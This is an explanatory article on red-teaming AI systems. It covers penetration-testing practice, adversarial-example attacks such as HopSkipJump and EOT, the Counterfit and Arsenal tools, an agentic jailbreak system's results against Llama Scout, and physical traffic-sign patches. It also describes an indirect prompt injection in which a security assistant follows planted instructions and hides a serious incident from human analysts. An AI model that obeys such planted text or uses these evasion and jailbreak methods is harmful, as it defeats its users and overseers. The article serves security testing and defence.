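# Red-teaming tools for AI components in machine vision, natural language and autonomous systems

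## What penetration-testing tools do and what AI components change

A red team is a group that imitates a real adversary, with permission, to find weaknesses in a system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it set teams to probe the security of classified systems. Security firms and government agencies now use red teams routinely. They also commission penetration tests, which are narrower exercises in which testers are authorised to try to break into a defined set of systems and then report how they did it.

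In 2023 the term "red-teaming" reached a wider public with a different meaning. At the hacker conference DEF CON that August, thousands of people signed up to try to make eight large language models misbehave, in a competition co-hosted by the White House. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, objected soon afterwards that this use of the term leaves out every AI system that is not a language model. Cameras that read road signs and software that steers vehicles can also fail under attack. Like chatbots, they contain an AI component, which is a trained model inside a larger system of ordinary software. Security testers have good tools for the ordinary software, but those tools were not designed to test whether a camera's model misreads a sign.

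### From agreed rules to final report

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In an invented example, a haulage company wants to know whether an outsider could open its depot gate by attacking the computer that controls it.

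In the planning phase, the company and the testers write down the rules of engagement: which machines the testers may attack, with which techniques, at what hours, and when they must stop. Management approves the plan before any testing begins. The plan also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access. Here the attacker wants the gate open, knows the company's internet addresses and can reach only systems exposed to the internet. NIST calls this an outsider scenario. In an insider scenario, the testers would start inside the network, usually with the access of an ordinary employee.

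Discovery begins with a scan. Nmap, a free scanning program, sends packets to a range of addresses and uses the replies to determine which machines are running and what services they offer. According to Debian's *nmap* manual page, the results include each application's name and version, the operating system and the type of packet filter in use. The version number matters because testers next compare their findings with databases of known flaws, such as the US National Vulnerability Database. A vulnerability scanner automates this comparison, but a person, though slower, can spot new or obscure flaws that it misses. Suppose the gate computer runs an old release of a web program, and the database lists a flaw in that release that lets outsiders read private files.

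A listed flaw is only suspected until testers confirm it by trying to exploit it, often with Metasploit, a framework that collects ready-made attacks as modules. According to Rapid7's *The Modules Page*, a module can include references to public catalogues of flaws, such as the CVE list, which gives each accepted flaw an identifier. Many modules also have a check function, which tests the target before the attack and returns one of a few fixed codes. "Appears" means that passive signs, such as a version number, point to the flaw. "Vulnerable" is used only when the check has exploited the bug and retrieved hard evidence, such as a file from the target. This rule serves as an oracle, the software-testing term for a rule or device that decides whether a test made the target fail.

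After one success, testers usually return to discovery. In the invented case, the private file contains a password, which the tester uses to get into the gate's control program and open the gate. NIST describes most penetration tests as a search for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one. Testers use many programs in this search, which explains the popularity of Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with a large collection of them.

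Reporting overlaps with the other phases because the testers keep logs throughout. At the end they describe each weakness, rate its risk and recommend a remedy. The haulage company installs the newer release and changes the password. The testers can then rerun the module to confirm that it no longer works.

This chain of tools depends on a catalogue that already lists the flaw, a target that shows clearly when an attack has worked, an attack that works repeatedly and, usually, a patch. Conventional attacks do not always work repeatedly, though one success is enough to prove that the flaw exists. Metasploit ranks its modules by reliability, and the lower ranks include attacks that succeed less than half the time on common platforms, or no more than 15 per cent of the time. Developers must also declare what a user should expect from a new module. Metasploit's *Definition of Module Reliability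 Side Effects and Stability* has one label for a module that should gain a session on the target every time it runs and another for a module that may gain a session only once.

### The same gate with a camera

Now the company installs a camera and a trained model, and lets the model decide which vehicles may enter. A real image model takes in thousands of pixel values. A toy version can do with two numbers between 0 and 1: x₁, how strongly the company's blue shows in the picture, and x₂, how strongly other colours show. The model computes

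score = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5

and the gate opens when the score is above zero. A stranger's van drives up with x = (0.4, 0.5). Its score is 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the gate rightly stays shut.

The stranger needs an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Write y for the correct answer, d for the alteration and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The basic problem is then to choose d so as to

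maximise L(x + d, y), with no entry of d larger than e in either direction.

The limit e keeps the alteration small, so that a person would still see the same van. (Researchers also measure the size of d in other ways, for instance by its length as a vector.)

The best alteration is easy to calculate for a linear model. The correct answer is "keep out", so the loss rises whenever the score rises. The stranger raises x₁, because its weight is positive, and lowers x₂, because its weight is negative, each as far as the limit allows. With e = 0.1, the best alteration is d = (+0.1, −0.1). The picture becomes (0.5, 0.4), the score becomes 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.2, and the gate opens. The common logistic loss, which here equals ln(1 + exp(score)), rises from 0.55 to 0.80.

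The alteration moved the score by e × (3 + 2) = 0.5. The van was only 0.3 short, so any e above 0.06 would have been enough. If the stranger had picked an alteration at random within the limit of 0.1, the chance of opening the gate would have been only one in twelve. The gap between a chosen alteration and a random one widens as the number of inputs grows, because many small changes in the right direction add up. In a linear model with 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, a change of 0.01 per pixel can move the score by 1. Modern image models are not linear, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the best direction at each one.

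How they find that direction depends on their access. In white-box testing, the tester has access to the model's internals. The tester can read the weights 3 and −2 directly from the toy model; with a neural network, the tester computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. In black-box testing, the tester has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. If the toy model displays its score, a black-box tester can query the original picture, then raise x₁ by 0.01, which raises the score from −0.30 to −0.27, then raise x₂ instead, which lowers it to −0.32. These three queries reveal both directions. The same method takes 10,001 queries for 10,000 pixels, and it stops working if the tester sees only whether the gate opens, because a small change to the input usually won't affect that. The tester may then try a transfer attack, which means preparing the attack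 on a surrogate model, a similar model that they can inspect, and then trying it on the real gate.

Nmap would have found the camera's computer and Metasploit might have broken into it, but neither would have found this weakness. No catalogue lists d, which is specific to one picture and one model. It is also hard to imagine a patch. The company can move the line between "open" and "shut" by retraining the model, but some vans will always score close to the line. In the toy model, with e = 0.1, the stranger can push any van that scores between −0.5 and 0 across it.

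Testers also need to define success more carefully than before. A success is model-level if the model produces a wrong output, such as a wrong score, and system-level if the whole product takes a wrong action, such as opening the gate. If the gate also requires a driver's card, a tester can repeatedly fool the model without getting a vehicle into the depot.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) bases its definition of penetration on this difference. Its example is a language-model assistant in a security operations centre, the office that monitors an organisation's alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant follows them, downgrades a serious incident and fails to pass it to a human analyst. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an instruction in third-party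 content makes a language model act against its user or developer. The attacker has stolen no password and altered no database, so the usual standard would not count this as a penetration. The paper proposes to count behaviour like this as a penetration if an attacker with the stated abilities could feasibly cause it and it defeats a purpose the system is meant to serve. A model error that meets only one of these conditions does not count.

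Their definition requires somebody to write the purposes down before the test begins, in terms that an observer can check, and for many products nobody has done this. Participants in a workshop behind CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) found no agreed best practice for such tests, and the centre lists what it means to "break" a model as an open question. Software does not resolve that question. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* describes how the judges at the red-teaming event GRT 2 spent a whole weekend evaluating every submitted report by hand.

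AI components also need repeated tests, because language models often give different answers to the same input and a printed sign looks different to a camera at dusk. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore ask testers to run a scenario many times and report how often it succeeded and under what conditions. In a conventional test, retrieving one file from the server is enough to prove a vulnerability, but one strange answer from a chatbot proves very little until the tester can connect it to something an attacker could do and the harm that would result.

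### The argument for new tools

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that, because of differences like these, security red teams should take over the testing of AI, with new tools and people who know the field. Most of them work at Carnegie Mellon University, several at its Software Engineering Institute. They say three properties set AI apart from traditional software: domain, emergence and opacity.

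Domain refers to the jobs that AI does. Trained models are now widely used for tasks that traditional software struggled with, such as recognising objects, translating and writing text, and driving. A tool for testing these models must deliver attacks through the kind of input they process. Nmap, for example, can send a packet to a camera but cannot place a van in its view. Security researchers have faced this problem before. Sinha and colleagues point out that the arrival of autonomous vehicles led to virtual simulators for assessing whether a cyberattack on vehicle communications could cause a collision.

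Emergence here means that models succeed and fail in ways people do not foresee. Some failures appear only in rare or critical situations, and a single piece of data can cause damage much further down the pipeline. Common software flaws, by contrast, tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a form that accepts unchecked input or a badly configured access control. A tester can look for these mistakes one by one, but there is no comparable list of what can go wrong with a vision model in fog.

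Opacity is the difficulty of explaining why a model failed, and white-box access does not remove it. Two weights fully explain the toy model's error, but a tester who has every weight of a large network can compute a successful attack and still have no explanation an engineer could act on.

Of these properties, domain is the clearest reason to build new tools, because a program that cannot produce images or sentences cannot test a model that takes them as input. Opacity is a weaker reason, as Sinha and colleagues concede, because security testers have long worked on closed-source programs they could observe only from outside. To address these properties, they ask for tools suited to machine vision, natural language and autonomy, for tests that vary the conditions and allow for randomness, and for methods of finding rare failures.

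They support the case by comparing 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming, recording which stages of an engagement each paper mentions. The comparison draws on an earlier review by several of the same researchers.

| | 99 AI red-teaming papers | 69 cyber red-teaming papers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on an AI component | in every paper | in none |
| Pre-engagement (agreeing goals and rules) | in none | part of a broader coverage of stages |
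| Scanning | in none | part of a broader coverage of stages |
| Vulnerability analysis | in none | part of a broader coverage of stages |
| Attack on ordinary software | in none | part of a broader coverage of stages |

A split this clean is somewhat suspect. A paper in which a team attacks a model would probably be classed as AI work whoever wrote it, which partly explains both the "every" and the "none" in the first row. Researchers publishing a new attack also have little reason to describe a contract or a port scan. Practice looks more mixed. CSET noted in 2023 that Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had described AI red teams whose work includes adversarial cybersecurity testing. The review's title refers only to generative AI, so the comparison may be weak evidence about people who test cameras or vehicles. It does show that newcomers will find almost no help in the research literature with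 the early stages of an engagement on an AI system.

Sinha and colleagues criticize the tools themselves more sharply. Kali Linux and Metasploit gather many well-maintained programs in one place. AI red-teaming tools, the researchers write, exist "largely as research code" that is often no longer maintained, was not designed for production-scale work, and concentrates on the model while ignoring most of the software around it. Maintenance matters because a tool can report a flaw that is not there. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 04/25/2026* (2026), a regular bulletin from the company behind the framework, lists four repaired bugs, one of which was a false positive. If a research tool has been abandoned, testers have to find such errors themselves.

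Two 2026 papers repeat parts of the complaint. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a single interface for attacks on image classifiers and generative models, arguing that existing tools require a separate library for each type of attack. Its creators are recommending their own product, so they have an interest in making this criticism. *AVISE* (2026) cites an earlier study's conclusion that most frameworks for testing language models treat each run in isolation, even though outputs vary between runs and need to be aggregated. It also names two tools with a wider range, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Counterfit, so the complaint somewhat overstates the lack of tools.

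### One profession or two

Some people in the field think that merging the two kinds of red team is a mistake. In Sinha and colleagues' summary of this view, AI and software are fundamentally different, so each needs testers who concentrate on its own core problems. People who hold this view think AI should have its own centres for coordinating the disclosure of flaws and its own bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding them. They argue that forcing AI red-teaming into cybersecurity's structures while the technology is changing so fast would hold it back.

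*AI Red Teaming* (Peterson, 2025) argues more strongly for separate teams. Peterson runs product marketing at TrojAI, which sells security for AI models, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. She writes that organisations need dedicated AI security teams and that trying to retrofit existing IT or security staff for the job is "inadequate and potentially dangerous". Conventional vulnerability databases do not capture prompt injection, and traditional scanners do not detect contaminated training data. A language model's behaviour also shifts with the context and the conversation history, and can become harmful without any flaw in the code. The work requires linguistics, psychology and data science as well as security, and many who are good at it started out as artists or writers.

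Sinha and colleagues reply that AI systems may be a different kind of system but still have the same kinds of vulnerabilities. An attacker takes the easiest way in, whether the flaw is in the AI or the software. At the depot that might be the altered van one day and the old web program the next, so a team that tests only one of them has not imitated the attacker. Secure parts can also fail in combination, and with the right controls engineers can build a secure system out of insecure parts, so somebody has to examine the whole system. They add that cyber red-teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and networked household devices, each of which once seemed entirely new.

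The point about attackers is convincing as it applies to testing. Majumdar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route, proposing to red-team the whole system across its life as well as the model inside it. The claim that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind is harder to accept, because the same paper argues at length that AI has its own failure modes and some flaws that no patch can remove. The reply also does little to answer the demand for separate disclosure centres, since a team can test the gate and the camera together and still need to report the two findings to different places. The Software Engineering Institute, where several of the paper's authors work, publishes a well-known guide to coordinated disclosure, so their side has an institutional stake too.

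The two sides differ less on staffing than their language suggests. Peterson wants a dedicated team that includes security professionals with AI expertise, data scientists and people skilled in manipulating prompts. Sinha and colleagues would add AI specialists to an existing security team. Both want the team to examine the system from end to end, including its connections to other software.

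## Counterfit and Arsenal put classifier attacks into familiar security tools

In 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a free command-line program that lets security testers attack trained models much as they attack servers with Metasploit. The company had surveyed 28 organisations, including Fortune 500 firms, governments and non-profits, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Counterfit began as a collection of scripts, each written to attack one model. Microsoft then turned it into a general tool, and the company's red team used it against its own production services.

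Counterfit takes most of its attacks from existing libraries. At launch, the main ones were TextAttack, which alters text, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists four threats that the library covers: evasion (altering an input to change what a model does), poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), extraction (stealing a model by querying it) and inference (attacking the privacy of the training data). This section is mostly about evasion, the problem at the depot gate.

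A Counterfit session follows the order a Metasploit user would expect. The tester selects a target, loads a library, picks an attack from a list, sets its options and runs it. Counterfit logs its actions and can repeat attacks on a schedule, so a team can compare a retrained model with an earlier baseline.

### What the tester still has to supply

Counterfit requires the tester to write a wrapper for each target, because every organisation feeds its models differently. A Metasploit module, by contrast, already contains the code for communicating with the program it exploits. Counterfit's wrapper loads or connects to the model and loads some sample inputs. During the attack, it passes each altered input to the model and returns the output in a standard form. A mistake in the wrapper can ruin the test. If it scales the pixels wrongly, for instance, the tester may be attacking a model that behaves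 quite differently from the one in use.

The attack must also suit the data. Microsoft's *Counterfit* documentation explains that HopSkipJump, an attack from ART, works on images and tables of numbers but not on the program's demonstration target for film reviews, which takes text.

Choosing a sensible goal is harder, and Counterfit helps little with it. The tester specifies which sample to alter and whether the attack must produce a particular wrong answer or just any wrong answer. The tester must also judge whether that answer would be useful to anyone. For example, another demonstration target detects credit fraud from a table of numbers. An attack could fool it by changing a column that no fraudster controls, and Counterfit would still record a success. At the launch, Microsoft quoted Matilda Rhode, a security researcher at Airbus, as saying it was vital to understand where attacks on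 a model's inputs "can be realized in the problem space".

### How HopSkipJump works from labels alone

HopSkipJump is a black-box attack that needs only the model's final answer, such as "open" or "shut". A tester could try it on the depot's toy model, which opens the gate when 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 is above zero. The stranger's van is at (0.4, 0.5), where small changes leave the gate shut, so the tester learns nothing from them.

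Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, avoid this difficulty by starting with an input that the model already gets wrong and working back towards the original. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the attack tries to

minimise the distance from x′ to x, while the model still gets x′ wrong.

Suppose the tester floods the van with coloured light, giving a picture of (0.9, 0.9), and the gate opens. The tester has used one query to get a wrong answer, but nobody would mistake the new picture for the original.

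The tester then searches for the decision boundary, the line where "shut" changes to "open". The tester tries the picture halfway between the original and the flooded one, and the gate opens. It stays shut at a quarter of the way and at three-eighths, then opens at seven-sixteenths. After these four queries the tester has a picture, (0.619, 0.675), that lies just on the open side of the boundary and 0.280 from the original.

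Small changes now become informative, since some of them close the gate. The tester makes B tiny changes of length s in different directions u₁ to u_B, writes a = +1 for each one that leaves the gate open and a = −1 for each one that shuts it, and averages:

estimated direction = (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_B u_B) / B.

The real algorithm draws its directions at random, but this example uses four chosen ones: more blue, less blue, more of the other colours and less of them, each by 0.01. The gate stays open for more blue and for less of the others, and shuts for the remaining two. The average is (0.5, −0.5), which points towards more blue and less of everything else. Without seeing any scores, the tester has found a direction about 11 degrees off the one in which the score rises fastest, (3, −2).

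The tester then moves in that direction. In round t, the step is the current distance from the original divided by √t, which here is 0.280 and leads to (0.817, 0.477). One query confirms that the gate opens; if it had not, the tester would have halved the step until it did. The new point is deeper in "open" territory, but a straight line from it to the original crosses the boundary closer to the original than before. With four more queries, the tester finds a picture near that crossing, (0.504, 0.494), which is 0.104 from the original.

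The round took 14 queries: one to start, four to search, four to probe, one to move and four to search again. The smallest alteration that could open the gate has a length of 0.083, so one round has come fairly close to the minimum, and further rounds can get closer.

Real images need many more queries. The search for the boundary must end very close to it, or nearly all the probes will return the same result and reveal little. With the tolerance that Chen and colleagues set, one search on a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels takes about 24 queries. Probing takes more, with 100 queries in the first round and 100√t in round t.

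Their test on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, used 100 pictures that the model had classified correctly. The table gives the median distance between the altered picture and the original, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Boundary Attack is an older method that also uses only labels.

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
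| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, one chosen wrong label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Boundary Attack, one chosen wrong label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |

A distance of 9.75 means a typical change of about 6 per colour value on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see, while a distance of 72 means a change of about 47, which is easy to see. It is therefore much easier for an attacker to get a photograph classified as anything but a stop sign than to get it classified as a particular other sign.

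An attack success rate, the share of pictures on which the attack met its goal, is not very informative for HopSkipJump without a limit on the size of the alteration. The attack has a misclassified picture from its first query. Chen and colleagues therefore count an attempt as a success only if the alteration is smaller than a stated threshold, and a tester using Counterfit must choose one too.

### A practitioner's trial

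Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* describes a security blogger's trial of the tool on Husky AI, the blogger's own practice model, which decides whether a picture shows a husky. The blogger tried to make the model classify a photograph of Shadowbunny, a plush rabbit, as a husky. The model had previously rated the photograph 98 per cent "not husky".

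The blogger wrote the wrapper by hand, loaded 1,316 sample images and ran HopSkipJump with its default options, which accept any wrong label, allow at most 50 rounds and start with 100 probes. The attack quickly produced an adversarial example, and the post calls the tool easy to use. But the picture was "pretty strongly perturbed", and the blogger suggested that different settings would improve it. This run might not count as a success by the standard of Chen and colleagues, depending on the threshold. Some other attacks from ART crashed, and the blogger had to debug Counterfit's own code because of mismatched image dimensions.

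The trial was also easier than a real attack because the wrapper called a copy of the model file directly. The blogger left the model's web address for a later post. If the default settings follow the published schedule, 50 rounds use about 24,000 queries on probing alone. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote, so attacking a single picture would take more than 13 minutes, and the attacker would pay for each query. Chen and colleagues also note that a service may treat a burst of nearly identical queries as fraud. The Husky AI test shows that a security tester can run a research attack in a weekend, but it is little evidence of how well the attack would work against a service that limits or monitors its users.

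### Arsenal adds the network

To use Counterfit, a tester must already have found the model. In March 2023 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, released a plug-in called Arsenal that also handles the steps before the attack. In its announcement, MITRE (2023) argued that other automated tools were better suited to researching particular flaws in a model than to testing it against the threats it would face inside a company's network.

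Arsenal runs in Caldera, MITRE's platform for imitating intruders automatically. A Caldera server sends commands to agents, which are small programs that testers have placed on machines in the network. Results from one command can be used in the next. An adversary profile is a list of commands that imitates one kind of attacker. Arsenal's profiles draw on two MITRE catalogues of attackers' methods, ATT&CK for conventional systems and ATLAS for systems that contain AI.

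One profile, the "ML Model Evader", combines the two kinds of attack that the haulage company faced. MITRE's *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* gives its steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The profile checks that Counterfit is installed, and installs it if necessary.
2. It collects the network addresses of the machine where the agent is running and lists the services open on that machine.
3. It scans for other machines on the network and for the services they offer, much as Nmap does.
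4. It looks for TorchServe, a program that makes trained models available over a network, and records which models each server holds.
5. It matches each model with the address that accepts inputs and returns predictions.
6. It builds a Counterfit target from each address and runs attacks such as HopSkipJump against it.

With this sequence, Arsenal partly addresses Sinha and colleagues' complaint that AI red-teaming tools leave out the software around the model. It also reduces the work of writing a wrapper, because TorchServe serves models in a uniform way, but a model behind any other kind of server still needs a hand-built target. A person also has to supply the goal by choosing which models to attack and which images to use.

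The profile begins with an agent already running inside the network, so it is an insider scenario in NIST's sense. It ends with a wrong prediction, which counts as a model-level success. At the depot, the profile could find the gate's model and compute an altered picture that the model would accept. It could not show that a stranger can get this picture in front of the camera, a separate problem that researchers have studied with altered road signs.

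Another of Arsenal's profiles, the "ML Model Thief", searches for files with extensions commonly used for trained models and exfiltrates them. An attacker who gets the weights this way can prepare white-box attacks without sending the target thousands of queries.

### Whether real attackers work this way

An adversary profile is meant to imitate a real attacker. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for the kind of attacker that research on adversarial examples describes. They found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example.

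They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

The researchers drew evidence about attackers' effort from a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector. Entrants saw only the detector's output and had to use as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries alone would therefore miss the time the winners spent, and the researchers found that attack papers never measured human time.

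HopSkipJump estimates a direction from labels rather than strictly computing a gradient. The point about effort still applies, because an attacker who can succeed with a few hundred informed guesses has little reason to send thousands of automated queries. Some systems would also stop the queries early. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers, the first of which are meant to block attacks at scale. The filter also doesn't return an instant verdict that an attacker could learn from.

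The evidence has gaps. Incident databases omit attackers who fool a model and are never caught. The phishing sample consisted of pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

Later papers disagree about how much the finding matters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) accepts the finding for network intrusion detectors, arguing that outsiders cannot query these detectors and that the features the detectors examine are too tightly linked to alter freely. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping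 the best. That is an assumption about attackers and does not show that anyone has done this.

The finding casts more doubt on the last step of Arsenal's Evader profile than on the earlier ones. Real intruders do scan networks and steal files, but one who has already reached a company's model server may well have easier ways to do harm than optimising a picture. A team that wants to imitate a likely attacker could begin with simple changes. Counterfit's image attacks include many of these, such as blurring, rotating, cropping and pasting text over a picture, and each takes very few queries to try.

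The evasion step has another use, whether or not attackers already work this way. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Caldera (Incubating)* page describes the platform as a way to test an organisation's detection as well as its defences. A company can run the profile to find out whether anyone notices 24,000 nearly identical requests to a model server.

### What became of the tools

MITRE and Microsoft said in 2023 that they planned to keep adding profiles and techniques, but public records suggest that this work soon stopped. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Counterfit's code had last changed on 4 October 2023 as of a check in March 2025. Arsenal's had last changed on 7 August 2023, about five months after the launch, as of a check in November 2024. The instructions in MITRE's *Arsenal* repository still specify version 18.04 or 20.04 of the Ubuntu operating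 system.

Intel Labs built a similar library, the Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit (MART), with funding from DARPA, the US military research agency. It let researchers assemble new attacks from standard parts. Intel described it as "research quality code" and warned that nobody would actively maintain it. According to a copy of MART's project page, Intel archived the project on 13 July 2026 and no longer accepts patches.

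ART has lasted longer. IBM donated it to the Linux Foundation, whose *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists the project as active, with three maintainers and a median response time of 30 days. Its pace has slowed, however, and in June 2026 OpenTrain AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* page listed the latest update as 180 days old. Caldera is also still in development, and MITRE (2026) is handing it over to the Apache Software Foundation while remaining involved. Arsenal benefits little from this, because MITRE's *Caldera* documentation does not list it among the plug-ins that the Caldera team maintains.

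This record supports the criticism by Sinha and colleagues that AI red-teaming tools often fall out of maintenance, with ART as a partial exception. The mathematics of HopSkipJump is as sound as it was in 2019, but the attack can stop running if any of the software it relies on breaks. Arsenal depends on Counterfit, which depends on ART, which depends on machine-learning libraries that change constantly.

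Intel Labs and MITRE have also turned to language models. Intel Labs has since released LLMart, a toolkit for testing how robust such models are (Cornelius, Arvinte and colleagues, *LLMart*). Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the first new scenarios in MITRE's recent work on imitating attackers use prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The team wrote them as scripts for Ansible, a tool that sets up computers automatically, so that users can swap in different models. In May 2026, MITRE was still planning the public release and the new Caldera plug-ins.

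The same project added a filter to ATLAS that separates mature techniques from emerging ones. This partly addresses Apruzzese and colleagues' concern, because ATLAS includes both attacks seen in the wild and attacks that only researchers have demonstrated, and a red team should know which kind it is imitating.

### An agent that chooses the attack

Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of Counterfit's creators, has since criticised the tool because users must understand many types of attack and tune them for each kind of data. He makes this criticism as first author of *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, which describes a system from the security company Dreadnode. The tester types a goal in ordinary language, and an agent built on a language model selects the attacks, writes a Python script to run them and reports the results.

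The system uses the same loop to attack classifiers and language models. It proposes an input, tries it on the target, scores the answer and refines the input. It has four attacks on classifiers, including HopSkipJump. For language models, it has more than 40 attacks, over 450 "transforms" (which reword or encode a request) and over 130 automatic scorers.

Dreadnode tested the system on Meta's language model Llama Scout, using 68 goals that involved harmful or biased content. The agent used three types of attack and five transform settings, one of which left the request unchanged. It carried out 674 attacks in about three hours, and the tester wrote no code. The attacks made 7,727 attempts in all, an average of between 11 and 12 each.

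The paper reports an attack success rate of 85 per cent. Its own breakdown is less dramatic:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share of 674 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak (the model complied) | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85 per cent corresponds to the 573 "findings" that the system recorded. Full and partial successes total only 421, so at least 152 of the findings must be attacks that the same system classed as refusals. Exactly 152 findings are rated "Low" in severity, which probably explains the difference. For most purposes 59.5 per cent is the better figure. It is a share of attacks, each with several attempts, so the rate per attempt would be lower.

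The scores came from a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge was Kimi K2, which also wrote the attacks, so any blind spot in that model could affect both the attacks and the grades. The paper acknowledges that judge models can exaggerate severity, for example by scoring an answer full of safety warnings as a complete jailbreak. The system lets a person correct the grades.

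The case study did not include a classifier, so it does not show how well the agent would choose between HopSkipJump and a simple blur. Dreadnode also did not compare the agent's choices of attack with those of human experts. The "Weeks" in the paper's title, "From Weeks to Hours", is the company's estimate of how long people take with older tools. The company did not time anyone doing the same job by hand.

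## Altered traffic signs tested on four production cars

An attacker who cannot feed altered images directly into a camera can only change what is in front of it. Researchers therefore print the alteration on a sticker or poster, known as a physical patch. Traffic signs are a popular target because many cars now use a camera to recognise signs and display them to the driver. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such cameras in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They then tried published patches on four production cars, and most failed.

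A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, while a false-sign attack (called an "appearing attack" in the literature) makes it report a sign that isn't there. The difference matters a great deal in a real car.

### Making a patch that survives the road

A printer shifts the colours of a patch. The camera then records the patch from varying distances and angles, in varying light, and adds noise. Any of these changes can make the patch ineffective.

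The depot's toy model opens the gate when 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 is above zero. The altered van at (0.5, 0.4) scores +0.2, so the gate opens. At dusk the camera might record only half of each value, (0.25, 0.2), which would lower the score to 0.75 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.15 and keep the gate shut.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including such changes in the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), starts from a range of transformations t that the attacker expects, such as rotating, shrinking or darkening the picture. It then searches for the altered picture x′ that will

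maximise the average, over all t, of: log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × distance between t(x′) and t(x).

Here x is the original picture, P is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer the attacker wants, and λ sets the penalty for a visible change. Averaging over every possible view is impossible, so at each step the program draws a new batch of random transformations, computes the gradient for that batch and adjusts the picture slightly. The method is white-box because it needs a model's gradient.

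An alteration generally has to be larger to work in a wider range of conditions, as Athalye and colleagues found in real models. In the toy example, the stranger can open the gate in full light with any alteration limit e above 0.06, but needs an e above 0.16 to open it at half light as well. Simulating more conditions does not always help. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that adding simulated weather did not improve patches against detectors of vehicles in aerial images, and may have weakened them.

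To test the method on solid objects, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, and allowed for random colour errors because the printer's accuracy varied. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The model labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and gave another wrong answer in 16. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and gave another wrong answer in 31.

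That model was a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, whereas a car needs a detector, which also locates the objects in a scene. One group had fooled classifiers with altered stop signs, but *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still detected those signs about as well as ordinary ones.

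Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then adapted the original attack, called RP2, to detectors. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each, so a hiding attack must keep the probability of "stop sign" below the detector's threshold in all 1,805 boxes. The new version of RP2 tries to

minimise the average, over many views, of the highest stop-sign probability in any box, plus a colour penalty, plus λ × roughness.

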